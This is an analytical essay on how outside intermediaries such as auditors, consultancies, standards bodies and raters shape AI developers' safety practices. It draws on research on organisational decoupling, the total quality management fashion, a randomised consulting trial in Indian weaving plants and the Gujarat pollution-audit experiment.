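# How auditors, consultancies and standards bodies influence AI developers' safety practices

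## What the intermediaries sell and what would count as real change

AI developers decide most of their own safety practices. They choose which tests to run on a model before release, how closely to guard it against theft and misuse, how many people work on these problems, and whether any of those people can delay a launch. Laws set some limits. Further pressure comes from intermediaries, which are outside organisations that neither build AI nor make law but advise, test, certify, rate or report on developers. They stand between developers and the customers, investors, officials and members of the public who want some assurance about what developers are doing.

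Auditing firms, consultancies and standards bodies have acted as intermediaries in other industries for decades. In AI they share this role with newer organisations that specialise in testing models. Few of them can order a developer to do anything, so their influence depends on offering something that the developer, or somebody the developer needs to satisfy, wants. They may therefore be too weak to change much, or they may bring about many changes on paper but few in practice, because documentation is the easiest thing for a client to buy.

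### What each one sells

| Intermediary | What it sells | Who usually pays | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | An opinion on whether a company's claims or controls meet stated criteria | The company under audit | Investors, customers, regulators |
| Evaluator | A test result, or a judgement of the risk that a developer's practices leave open | The developer, a government or charitable donors | The developer's own decision-makers, officials, the public |
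| Consultancy | Advice, or staff to do part of the work | The client | The client's managers and board |
| Standards body | The text of a standard | Members, and buyers of the text | Certifiers, purchasing departments, lawmakers |
| Certifier | A certificate that an organisation or product meets a standard | The company that wants the certificate | Business customers |
| Rater | A grade or a ranking | Donors, subscribers or the companies under review | Journalists, investors, job-seekers |
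| Business press | A story | Readers and advertisers | Managers who want to know what their rivals are doing |

Some evaluators test an AI model from outside the developer, while embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with access meant to approach that of an employee. Certifiers are themselves supervised by an accreditation body, which officially recognises that they are competent and impartial enough to certify.

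In several of these trades, one party pays for the product and another relies on it. An audited company, for example, pays for an opinion that its investors and customers read, so the auditor owes a duty to those readers but has a financial reason to please the company.

The word "audit" also covers very different services. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen describes how her team examined assessment efforts, probably hundreds by her estimate, and sorted them by scope and independence. Scope runs from open exploration of a system, with no fixed idea of what will turn up, to checking whether a single number or commitment holds true. Independence runs from the developer's own staff, through contractors who may face limits on what they can share, to outsiders with no contract. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools using a specific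 bias metric. Bogen considers this approach good for comparing companies but poor for discovering new forms of discrimination. She also notes that outsiders with no ties to a company may lack the access they need to check whether its data are accurate.

Standards differ in a similar way. *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) contrasts the environmental standard ISO 14000, which concerns process improvements, with the Forest Stewardship Council's standard, which sets absolute performance requirements. A management-system standard, like ISO 14000, lists the processes an organisation must have but does not specify how clean or safe the product must be.

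### Three pressures towards sameness

The sociology of organisations offers one explanation for why a developer would want any of this. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) argues that once a field has taken shape, managers who try to change their organisations end up making them more alike, and it attributes this to three pressures.

Coercive pressure comes from anyone with the power to impose a rule, which is usually a state but can be a large customer. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) gives the example of a firm that needs an ISO certificate before it can become a supplier. Mimetic pressure is the pull to imitate peers who look successful or influential, and is strongest when managers are unsure what works. Normative pressure comes largely from professions, whose members train in similar ways and take the same ideas of proper practice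 from one employer to the next.

*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells how DiMaggio and Powell saw these pressures at WNET, a public television station in New York. The Reagan administration had slashed the government funding the station relied on, so it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It was also open to the copying that uncertainty encourages and to the habits that employees bring from other companies. WNET had many small, autonomous departments. Consultants advised a more top-down structure to "make the sleepy nonprofit seem modern", after which it looked like any other broadcaster. The two sociologists likened consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went, because the firms spread a few organisational models across the whole country.

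Each pressure creates an opportunity for some intermediary. Certifiers gain business when big customers start to demand certificates. Consultancies and the business press tell anxious managers what the leading companies do. Auditors bring their profession's own idea of a well-run firm to every client.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Boxenbaum and Jonsson reviewed three decades of research and found it difficult to say how far it supports the claim that organisations converge. Researchers measured similarity in different ways, and most studied how a practice spread without checking whether the adopters ended up alike. One study in the review, of public organisations in the United Kingdom, found high similarity when it measured compliance with outside pressure, and much less when it measured convergence on a common practice. So the three pressures explain fairly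 well why organisations adopt a practice, but they are a poor guide to what organisations then do with it.

### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why organisations might adopt procedures without following them in practice. Organisations take on offices, programmes and procedures that society regards as proper, and doing so wins them legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures work. When the procedures interfere with daily work, the organisation keeps both but lets them operate separately, a separation known as decoupling. Meyer and Rowan's examples are hospitals that treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools that play down measures of achievement. Decoupling lasts because the people involved assume good faith and avoid looking closely. Meyer and Rowan also describe consultants as professionals who "bring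 external blessings" and whose fees are often hard to justify by productivity gains.

*Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, by Westphal and Zajac, describes how large American corporations responded to outside pressure in the late 1980s and early 1990s to show that they could control their managers. Many adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. Some bought the shares, but others spent amounts that did not match the programmes they had adopted.

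Boxenbaum and Jonsson infer that an organisation with a gap of this kind will try to avoid scrutiny, or at least to control how it happens. This is relevant to any developer that picks its own evaluator and negotiates what the evaluator may see.

Decoupling can occur between means and ends as well as between policy and practice. In means-ends decoupling, staff follow the policy, but it fails to bring about the intended result. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this form has become more common and more consequential. A developer that ran every test in its safety policy, on schedule and in good faith, would be in this position if the tests could not detect the behaviour that mattered. When people try to monitor work whose link to its purpose is obscure, Bromley and Powell expect internal structures to grow more complex, reform to become endless,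 and resources to drift away from the core goal.

Wijen argues that fixing one form can worsen the other. He is writing about voluntary sustainability standards in fields where outsiders struggle to see what companies do, what causes what, and how large the effects are. To stop companies from faking compliance, standards bodies write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. These rigid rules leave little room for judgement and fit badly with a complicated problem that differs from place to place. His argument is conceptual, but the studies he reviews are at least consistent with it. Some found that sustainability standards improved outcomes, some found a modest effect, and some found no effect or a negative one.

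The room for decoupling depends on what outsiders can inspect. Meyer and Rowan observe that customers and governments can examine a car and discredit a bad one, but that discrediting a high-school graduate is much harder. An AI model is like the car in some respects, since a customer soon finds out whether it writes working code. Its safety is more like the graduate's schooling, because a buyer can't easily see whether the model would behave differently under unusual conditions, or whether the developer would notice. But Meyer and Rowan warn against assuming that an industry's product will always be equally hard to judge, because people sometimes redefine a product in ways that make judging it easier. Better tests could make AI safety easier to judge, and some intermediaries build them.

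People in the field use "safety-washing", modelled on "greenwashing", to mean misleading others into thinking that an AI product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when it isn't. A company might publicise a large safety team but give it no power, or favour safety research that suits its products. Safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions, while researchers still disagree about which approach to AI safety is right. A critic can therefore end up applying the word to anyone who backs a different approach.

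A gap between policy and practice doesn't prove bad faith either. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews inside and around 17 multinational corporations. Where managers knew much more than outsiders did, they decoupled policy from practice intentionally. Where outsiders wanted incompatible things, decoupling emerged because managers disagreed about what was being asked of them. AI developers face both conditions at once, so motive is a poor basis for judging them.

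### Inside the ethics teams of the early 2020s

There is some direct evidence on decoupling in technology companies, though it is now dated. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible-AI teams; four worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers approached more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The responsible-AI teams dealt mainly with fairness and similar harms, so the study provides little direct evidence about the groups that now test models for dangerous capabilities.

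Colleagues were friendly and hardly anyone opposed the ethics workers' aims, but trouble came when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled time and money. The ethics staff generally had no authority to require a change before release, and what got fixed depended on who happened to care. Companies rewarded what they could measure, such as revenue and monthly users, and fairness was hard to measure. When ethics workers offered engineers a tool for measuring it, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no answer. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships on which the work depended; one intern had three bosses in three months.

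Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% reported having made recommendations that were not implemented. Because this figure counts auditors rather than recommendations, it is compatible with clients acting on most of the recommendations they receive.

### Distinct, affordable, and possibly useless

Put these pieces together and an argument emerges about what intermediaries are likely to sell.

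An intermediary that depends on sales needs a product its client can distinguish from what the client already has. A consultancy that recommends last year's programme under the same name has nothing new to sell, and research on management fashions starts from this point. The client must also be able to afford to adopt the product. Wijen makes this point about voluntary standards, which firms adopt only when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs of certification and of adapting to the standard. No developer would buy an audit that required it to stop work for a year, however distinctive the audit was.

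Both conditions concern what the client can see and must pay, not whether the product reduces any risk. A useless product that meets both will sell as well as an excellent one unless someone who matters to the client can tell the difference. That could be a customer who might leave, an insurer who might charge more, a regulator who might intervene, or an engineer who might resign. These people can reward effectiveness only if they can observe it. Otherwise, competition among sellers pushes them towards whatever is most visible for the money.

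Suppose a hypothetical developer can buy one of two products. A certificate costs 0.5 million dollars and cuts the risk of a serious accident by 2%. An audit with the power to delay a release costs 50 million, mostly in lost sales, and cuts the risk by 20%. Customers cannot tell the two apart, so either one brings in 5 million dollars of extra business. The developer gains 4.5 million from the certificate but would lose 45 million on the audit, so it buys the certificate.

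If the only change is that customers can now tell the two products apart, they still value the certificate at 5 million but value the audit at 80 million. The audit then yields a gain of 30 million, so the developer buys it. The developer switches once customers value the audit at more than 54.5 million, which is the audit's cost plus the 4.5 million the developer could have made from the certificate.

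The example leaves out the developer's own stake in avoiding an accident, and that can change the answer. Go back to customers who cannot tell the products apart, and write *L* for the loss that the developer itself expects from accidents if it buys neither product. The certificate saves it 0.02*L* and the audit 0.20*L*. The audit is the better purchase when

0.20*L* − 45 > 0.02*L* + 4.5,

that is, when *L* is above 275 million dollars. A developer with that much to lose would choose the audit even if no customer ever noticed. But *L* contains only the developer's losses. If an accident would mostly hurt other people, their losses stay out of the sum unless a court, a law or the developer's conscience puts them in.

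Moral motives also matter. Wijen lists them alongside commercial motives and the wish for recognition as reasons for adopting a standard, and some intermediaries have motives besides revenue. People who care about the result can resist the drift that the argument predicts.

### What can be said for the feasible product

The best reply to this is that a measure does no good until somebody adopts it. The certificate in the invented example cuts risk by 2%, which is better than nothing, and it costs $250,000 per percentage point, compared with $2.5 million for the audit. Buying it is a mistake only if it replaces something the developer would otherwise have done.

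A new product can also introduce a new practice. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies, and found that they got changes adopted by presenting them as preparation for regulation or as product quality. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and offered to help them make a better product. Both approaches make a practice easier to accept. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees often succeeded in spreading their methods across a company by formalising release processes, writing documentation and building reusable tools.

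Edelman's 1992 research on equal-employment law in the United States, cited by Boxenbaum and Jonsson, points the same way. It found that organisations changed their structures first and their practices later, even though they had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. An office set up for show can later be staffed by people who take the job seriously.

However, Ahlawat and colleagues also found in *Minimum Viable Ethics* that concerns unrelated to compliance or product quality rarely led to action, and that a significant gap remained between the practices staff had set up and the direction of the products. So the two sides agree that feasible measures spread, but disagree about whether a cheap measure leads to more expensive ones or satisfies everybody and stops there. No general theory settles that, so it has to be checked case by case.

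### Four tests

A change is substantive here if it alters resources, measured risk or decisions that require the developer to give something up. Otherwise, it is superficial. Four questions help apply this definition. Did a decision that required giving something up change? Did staff, money or authority move? Did the change last once keeping it required a sacrifice? Did a result that outsiders can measure improve?

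The question about decisions comes first because a developer can publish a policy, commission a report and thank the evaluator without doing anything differently. Bogen has seen companies carry on as before after an assessment identified a problem, so she wants people to decide the consequences of a finding before the assessment begins. A postponed release, a cancelled training run or a safeguard that slows the product is much better evidence of real change, because the company gave something up.

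One postponed release might be the result of luck or one stubborn vice-president. Moving staff, money or authority makes similar decisions more likely in future, whoever makes them. Authority is the easiest of the three to overlook. The companies that Ali and colleagues studied had hired ethics staff without giving them the authority to insist on changes before a launch, and those staff sometimes had to persuade product teams to pay for ethics work out of project budgets.

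Whether a change will last needs a separate check. A commitment to pause at some level of danger is easy to keep while every model is far below that level. Similarly, announcing a share buyback programme did not guarantee that a company would spend the money. Durability depends on how the company behaves when a competitor is ahead or a deadline is close, so a change that nobody has yet had a reason to reverse is still untested.

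A developer could do well on all of this and still be working hard at the wrong thing. Because of this gap between means and ends, we also need to ask about results. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly calls for research on corporate social responsibility to examine how companies' activities affect society and the environment, not just whether companies carry them out. For AI, this is the hardest test to apply because nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen. Outsiders must rely on substitutes, such as how often a safeguard fails under attack, how many incidents occur, or whether an evaluator catches a deliberately planted fault. Each substitute can mislead, and a developer may improve its score without becoming safer. Where no measurement exists, the fair conclusion is that the results are unknown.

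Passing the tests would show that a developer changed its practices, but not that the intermediary caused the change. A law, an accident or a rival's announcement at around the same time may have caused it instead. Timing and the developer's own account of its reasons help a little in identifying the cause, though a company has some interest in crediting an outside expert. The most persuasive evidence is a comparison with similar companies that did not buy the product, but such comparisons are scarce because there are only a handful of leading AI developers.

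## Total quality management: how consultants and the business press spread a practice

There are too few leading AI developers for such comparisons, but researchers have made them for total quality management (TQM), an older practice that consultancies and business magazines promoted. Hundreds of American companies and hospitals adopted TQM in the 1980s and 1990s. They differed in when they adopted it and how thoroughly, with some doing so in name only, and several research teams compared the results.

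Under total quality management (TQM), a company was supposed to organise all its work around quality. Inspectors had traditionally discarded faulty goods at the end of the line, but under TQM employees looked for the step that produced the faults and changed it. One technical tool was statistical process control, in which workers chart measurements from a process and investigate any that fall outside the usual range. TQM also involved training courses, teams that met to propose improvements, and more say for ordinary workers. A company could set up teams and courses within weeks, but the charts required people who understood statistics.

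An earlier and simpler version was the quality circle, a group of workers who met to discuss how to improve quality. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, collected figures on its rise and fall. In a New York Stock Exchange survey, nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting quality circles between 1980 and 1982. Two researchers estimated the share among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, at 90%. A later survey found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted circles in the 1980s had abandoned them by 1987. The number of articles about circles rose quickly, began to fall after 1983 and was back at its old level by 1986. Abrahamson also plotted the thickness of the yearly proceedings of the International Association of Quality Circles, which rose and fell in the same way.

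The term TQM appeared in the mid-1980s. According to the article *Total Quality Management*, its promoters relied on a fairly small number of success stories, such as Xerox, Motorola and Hewlett Packard, along with Japan's experience, national campaigns and prizes like the American Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award. Staw and Epstein (2000) observed in *What Bandwagons Bring* that many academics joined consultants and business writers in praising TQM.

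### Why the techniques keep changing

In Abrahamson's theory of management fashion, people expect managers to use the most efficient means to important ends and to keep improving their methods. Often nobody knows which method is most efficient, so managers adopt the ones that investors, employees and customers believe to be efficient. No method can stay favored for long, because management would then seem to have stopped progressing. Abrahamson defines a management fashion as a fairly short-lived shared belief that a technique is at the forefront of rational progress in management.

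Consultancies, management gurus, business magazines and business schools compete to supply these beliefs. Abrahamson divides their work into four stages. They create techniques or rediscover forgotten ones, select those managers seem likely to want, build a case for them, and publicise it. The case has to persuade managers that they have a serious problem and that the technique is the best way to solve it. Some suppliers offer research as evidence. Others argue, in effect, that Japanese firms used quality circles during Japan's boom, so American firms should install them too.

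The suppliers want to be first to a trend because latecomers look behind the times. Even a consultancy whose technique works well therefore has a reason to replace it.

Some of the demand is psychological. Managers want to seem original without seeming odd, and companies with high reputations look for something new once less admired companies have copied them. But Abrahamson also attributes demand to real problems, such as growing foreign competition or customers who have become fussier about quality, which managers need methods to address. In a reply to readers, *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* (1996), he complained that both his critics and his admirers had missed this. Some readers had objected that psychology had nothing to do with the popularity of management techniques, while others had congratulated him on exposing unethical consultants. He argued that fashions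 deserve serious attention because they are more than psychology. On this view, a fashionable technique can also be a good one, and he cites job enrichment, which had solid research behind it.

Parts of the theory had little evidence behind them in 1996. Abrahamson wrote that virtually nothing was known about how suppliers select techniques, and he knew of few studies on how their arguments reach managers. One of these found that hospitals were more likely to adopt a matrix structure, in which employees report to two bosses, when the press covered it more. The coverage may have persuaded hospitals, or journalists may have been writing about what hospitals were already doing.

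*Coevolution in Management Fashion*, by Strang, David and Akhlaghpour, offers a less cynical account, based on a computer model in which companies and consultants have limited information and copy whichever of their peers are performing best. The paper contrasts this with the picture of consultants as "rhetorical wizards" who engineer each wave. If this account is right, consultants can sincerely believe in the fashions they spread, so their sincerity is poor evidence that the product works.

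### Journalists, generalists and specialists

Abrahamson and Fairchild's *Management Fashion* (1999) found that writing about quality circles was emotional, enthusiastic and poorly reasoned as the fashion rose, and more careful and qualified as it fell. They call this pattern superstitious collective learning, meaning that people as a group draw lessons about what works without good grounds for them. Managers who read about quality circles at the height of their popularity, when most companies were deciding, therefore had the worst information.

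Academic research also came late. Spell (1999), in *Where do management fashions come from, and how long do they stay?*, traced publications on five techniques, including quality circles, benchmarking and pay for performance. The results supported his expectation that fashions appear in the popular press before academic journals. Some delay is unavoidable because researchers can't study the effects of a practice until somebody has adopted it, and a company that waits for their results will be a late adopter.

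The supply of consultants changed in a similar way. *When fashion is fleeting* (David and Strang, 2006) found that the firms selling TQM services during the boom tended to be generalists with weak links to its technical foundations. After the bust, specialists in quality control made up a growing share of the market. *TQM Fades PDQ*, a short press account in Governing, repeated the study's term for the opportunists, "fashion surfers". Clients who bought TQM during the boom were therefore more likely to get an adviser who knew little about quality control than clients who bought it later.

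Only some of the generalists moved to the next popular practice. *Crossing the management fashion border* examines which American consultancies that offered TQM services between 1992 and 2004 took up business process reengineering, a fashion for redesigning a company's work from scratch. A consultancy's capabilities and how it saw itself affected the decision. As reengineering declined, a firm's capabilities mattered more and the influence of its network mattered less. A decline in a practice's popularity may therefore improve the market by driving out the sellers with the least to offer, though it can also drive out clients who would have benefited.

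### Enlarging the threat

Abrahamson notes that some promoters try to frighten managers about what will happen to them if they ignore a problem. Foreign competition was a real threat to American manufacturers, and it is hard to tell now how much of the alarm was excessive. Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992), in *Professional Construction of Law*, studied a threat that is easier to check.

American employers could traditionally dismiss most workers for any reason or none, but courts in many states began to recognise exceptions. For example, a court might treat a staff handbook as an implied contract if it suggested that the company would dismiss people only for good cause. Edelman and her colleagues compared articles on wrongful discharge in personnel journals and practitioners' law journals with the courts' actual record, and concluded that the articles greatly exaggerated the danger to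 employers. The articles also recommended precautions, such as rewriting handbooks and documenting dismissals more carefully, which gave personnel managers and employment lawyers more work and more influence.

This could happen without any dishonesty. An employment lawyer mostly meets employers who are in trouble, and an article about a ruinous verdict is more interesting than one about a claim that failed. But the professionals who described the danger were also selling protection from it, and few of their readers could correct them. The researchers could because courts keep records. No such records exist for a kind of accident that has never happened, so a seller could exaggerate or understate the danger to a worried client without anyone being able to prove it. The study is evidence that professionals can inflate a threat, which is a reason to look for independent estimates, but it doesn't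 show whether any particular warning about AI is inflated.

### What the adopters gained

The largest comparison, *Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997), combined a survey with archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals. It found that early adopters tailored TQM to their own circumstances to be more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by using the standard form of the programme. According to Staw and Epstein, the study measured legitimacy by a national accreditation organisation's rating.

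Westphal and colleagues also looked at hospitals' alliances with other hospitals. They predicted that an early adopter whose partners had TQM would conform less to the usual programme, presumably because it could learn from them what suited its own needs. They expected a late adopter with such partners to conform more. They also expected conformity to go with higher legitimacy and lower efficiency. The evidence supported this general picture, in which early adopters learn from other hospitals how to solve their own problems and late adopters learn what a respectable hospital is supposed to look like.

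But the hospitals chose when to adopt. Early adopters may have had better managers or more waste to remove, in which case a late adopter might have gained little even from a carefully adapted programme. Staw and Epstein also caution that hospitals are heavily regulated and have little choice about following accepted practice. A company that can ignore an accreditation body might behave differently.

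They therefore studied 100 of the largest US industrial corporations. They counted the press articles that linked each company with quality programmes, work teams or employee empowerment, and adjusted for company size. They also calculated these articles as a share of all articles about the company. For a measure closer to actual practice, they used a list of TQM companies compiled by the researchers Easton and Jarrell.

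To make that list, Easton and Jarrell reviewed material on over 500 firms and approached 207 that seemed to have TQM. Seventeen turned out not to have it and 14 declined to take part. Easton, a former senior examiner for the Baldrige award, then interviewed a senior manager at each of the remaining 176, usually the vice president or director responsible for quality. He and Jarrell rejected 53 firms because their TQM efforts were inadequate, and dropped another 15 for lack of performance data. So 30% of the firms interviewed had a reputation for TQM but little of it in practice, even judging by the account of a manager who had reason to present it well.

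Staw and Epstein found no improvement in company performance from any of their measures over periods of three to five years. Companies did somewhat worse in 1995 if quality programmes had taken up a larger share of their press coverage in 1994, but that pattern did not appear over the longer periods.

Their result for performance is less conclusive than it sounds. For companies on Easton and Jarrell's list, the estimated change in performance was 0.16, with a standard error of 0.18, on a scale where one unit is close to the standard deviation, or typical spread, among companies. The 95% range runs from about −0.2 to +0.5, so a very large average benefit looks unlikely, but the data are compatible with a moderate one. When Easton and Jarrell analysed their own 108 firms in 1998, they found that accounting results and share returns improved after adoption, and improved more in firms with more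 advanced TQM. These results suggest that serious TQM may have helped but having a reputation for it did not.

Reputation did improve, as measured by *Fortune* magazine's yearly survey, in which executives, outside directors and financial analysts rate companies. After controlling for size, financial performance and earlier reputation, Staw and Epstein found that companies on the TQM list gained about 0.35 points, when the average rating was 6.67 and the standard deviation 0.88. Press coverage added to a company's reputation even after accounting for whether the company had put TQM into practice. Raters also thought companies linked with these techniques were more innovative and better managed.

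Chief executives also benefited. Those whose companies had more coverage of this kind received higher salaries and bonuses, after allowing for company size, performance and several other influences on pay. There was no such effect on long-term pay, such as share options. An executive can gain from a programme that does nothing for the company, so an executive who hires a consultancy to run one may have less reason than the shareholders to ask whether it works.

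*The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management* (Zbaracki, 1998) helps explain how talk about TQM diverged from its practice, drawing on interviews with 9 to 16 people in each of five varied organisations. Zbaracki distinguishes technical TQM, which includes the statistical methods, from rhetorical TQM, which is largely what people say about it. Some employees did not know what TQM was, and others were intimidated by the statistics, while success stories circulated and encouraged more talk of success. The organisations could all report that they had TQM while doing quite different things under that name.

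### Five months in Indian weaving plants

None of this shows that consultants are useless. Bloom, Eifert, Mahajan and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, tested their value in a randomised trial, which avoids the problem that well-managed companies may be the first to seek advice. The trial covered 28 plants owned by 17 textile firms near Mumbai. The researchers hired a large international consultancy and gave the firms its services for free.

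Consultants spent a month in each plant, treatment and control, and assessed how well it followed 38 practices, such as recording fabric defects by type, maintaining looms on a schedule and keeping track of stock. They then stayed another four months in the treatment plants only, to help managers put the practices into operation.

Treatment plants increased their use of the 38 practices by about 38 percentage points, and control plants, which received only a diagnosis, by about 12. The diagnosis therefore had some effect, but most of the change came with on-site help. Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17% in the first year, as quality and efficiency improved and managers cut excess stock. Bloom and colleagues calculated that annual profits rose by over $300,000 per plant.

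Many owners had not already adopted these profitable practices because they had not heard of them or did not believe they would pay. Some thought their quality was fine because it was no worse than that of other local firms. The outside advisers had information that their clients lacked, which is the best justification for consulting.

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan, McKenzie and Roberts, 2020) reports what the researchers found when they returned to the plants in 2017. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted during the trial, but the treatment plants were still well ahead of the control plants in both practices and performance. The practices had spread to other plants within the same firms, but hardly at all to other firms in the study. Two of the most common reasons managers gave for dropping practices were that a plant manager had left and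 that directors had too little time.

The Indian plants differed from the typical American buyer of TQM in ways that made it harder to adopt practices in name only. A visitor could check whether a plant logged its defects, whereas "commitment to quality" could mean almost anything. Owners could see defects and output change within months. The consultants also worked alongside managers long enough to help when new routines ran into problems. The researchers chose and paid the consultancy, so it did not have to design something the owners would want to buy. The trial was small and the plants were poorly managed at the start, so a well-run company should not expect a gain of 17%.

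### TQM and the weaving trial under the four tests

TQM has a mixed record of getting firms to make sacrifices. Easton and Jarrell found 108 firms that had made serious efforts across most of their business, which must have taken time and money. But many others earned the reputation without that effort. Managers at the weaving plants changed how they ran the factory day to day but gave up little else, because the advice was free and profits rose.

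Both cases involved changes in staff and authority, at least on paper. Many American companies appointed a vice president or director of quality, but the title alone is not evidence that this person could stop a production line. The weaving trial didn't permanently change who was in charge, which may be why a practice could end when one manager left.

Most large firms that adopted quality circles dropped them within a few years. The weaving practices lasted longer, but about half still disappeared within nine years, even though they made money for the firms that used them. This should worry anyone who hopes that good practices will sustain themselves. A safety practice that delays a product or reduces its revenue would not even have that financial incentive to keep it in place.

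The weaving trial provides the clearest evidence of measurable improvement, because productivity rose and comparison with a control group showed that the consultants caused the increase. Outsiders could also measure profits and share returns at American firms that adopted TQM, but researchers disagreed about whether these improved. In Staw and Epstein's data, the clearest gains were in other executives' and analysts' opinions of the firms and in top executives' pay.

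## Pollution audits in Gujarat and nuclear plant reviews in the United States: who pays and who enforces

Unlike the consultants in the Indian weaving trial, most auditors work for a company that picks, pays and can replace them. AI developers can usually replace their evaluators too. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditors. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and randomly chose which plants would come under a new audit system.

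### Readings just under the limit

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send a yearly environmental audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the old system, each plant hired a private audit firm. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollution in the plant's air and water.

The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, and the board had to recertify them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported. The board thought the reports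 too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, partly on the grounds that the board never followed them up.

To find out how inaccurate the reports were, Duflo and colleagues sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. For particulates from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the engineers found 19% in that range. Auditors had reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59%.

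Unlike the auditors' readings, the engineers' readings did not bunch just below the limit, as they would have if plants were spending just enough on filters to comply. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because reporting a figure just under the limit is cheaper than measuring a low one. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

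### The new system

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Of these, 233 had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random for 2009 and 2010. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. College engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

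In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### The auditor's choice as a calculation

Suppose that an auditor's client is over the limit. An honest auditor earns the fee *F*, spends *c* on taking the readings, and runs a chance *q* of losing a client whose future business is worth *V*. A dishonest auditor earns the same fee without taking the readings, but runs a chance *d* of getting caught, which would cost *P*. The two choices are worth

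honest report: *F* − *c* − *qV*

false report: *F* − *dP*

so honesty pays better when *dP* is larger than *c* + *qV*.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit costs the auditor about 26,000 rupees more. The other figures in this example are invented. Under the old system, an auditor who files an unfavorable report has a 50% chance of losing a client worth 40,000 rupees. An auditor who files a false report has a 2% chance of being caught, with a penalty of 500,000 rupees. If the fee is 24,000 rupees, the honest auditor loses 22,000 rupees on average, while the dishonest one gains 14,000.

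Under the new system, *q* falls to zero because the plant can't dismiss its auditor. If the repeat measurements raise *d* to 20% and *P* stays the same, the honest auditor gains 19,000 rupees and the dishonest one loses 55,000.

| Reform | Its effect on the calculation |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Cuts *q*, because a plant can't drop an auditor over a bad report |
| Payment from a central pool | Keeps *F* the same whatever the auditor reports |
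| A higher fixed fee | Lets *F* cover *c*, and raises *P* because auditors have better-paid work to lose |
| Repeat measurements | Raise *d* |
| Pay for accuracy | Adds a reward of up to 17,500 rupees for honesty |

Auditors receive the fee whether they report honestly or not, so raising it does not by itself make honesty the better choice. Duflo and colleagues expect that without monitoring, auditors would have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant.

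The result also depends heavily on *P*, and in the first year nobody had told the auditors what would happen if they filed false reports. With these numbers, an auditor would have to expect a penalty of more than 130,000 rupees, nearly three times the fee, for honest reporting to pay better. Paying auditors for accuracy lowers that threshold to 42,500 rupees if false reports move an auditor from the top pay band to the bottom one.

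### More honest reports and less pollution

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. They still placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, where the engineers found 14%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better firms.

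The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because the plants received them as a package. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy, which began a year later. When this incentive started, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump under the old system. Tentative evidence also suggests that a repeat measurement made auditors more careful afterwards. No evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or of payment from the pool, so a regulator that copied only one of them could not count on the same result.

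The plants also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% range from about 0.02 to 0.41. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network to which the economists belong, gives the fall as 28%. The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because part of the estimated fall comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimate dropped to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine, since those plants had a record of violations.

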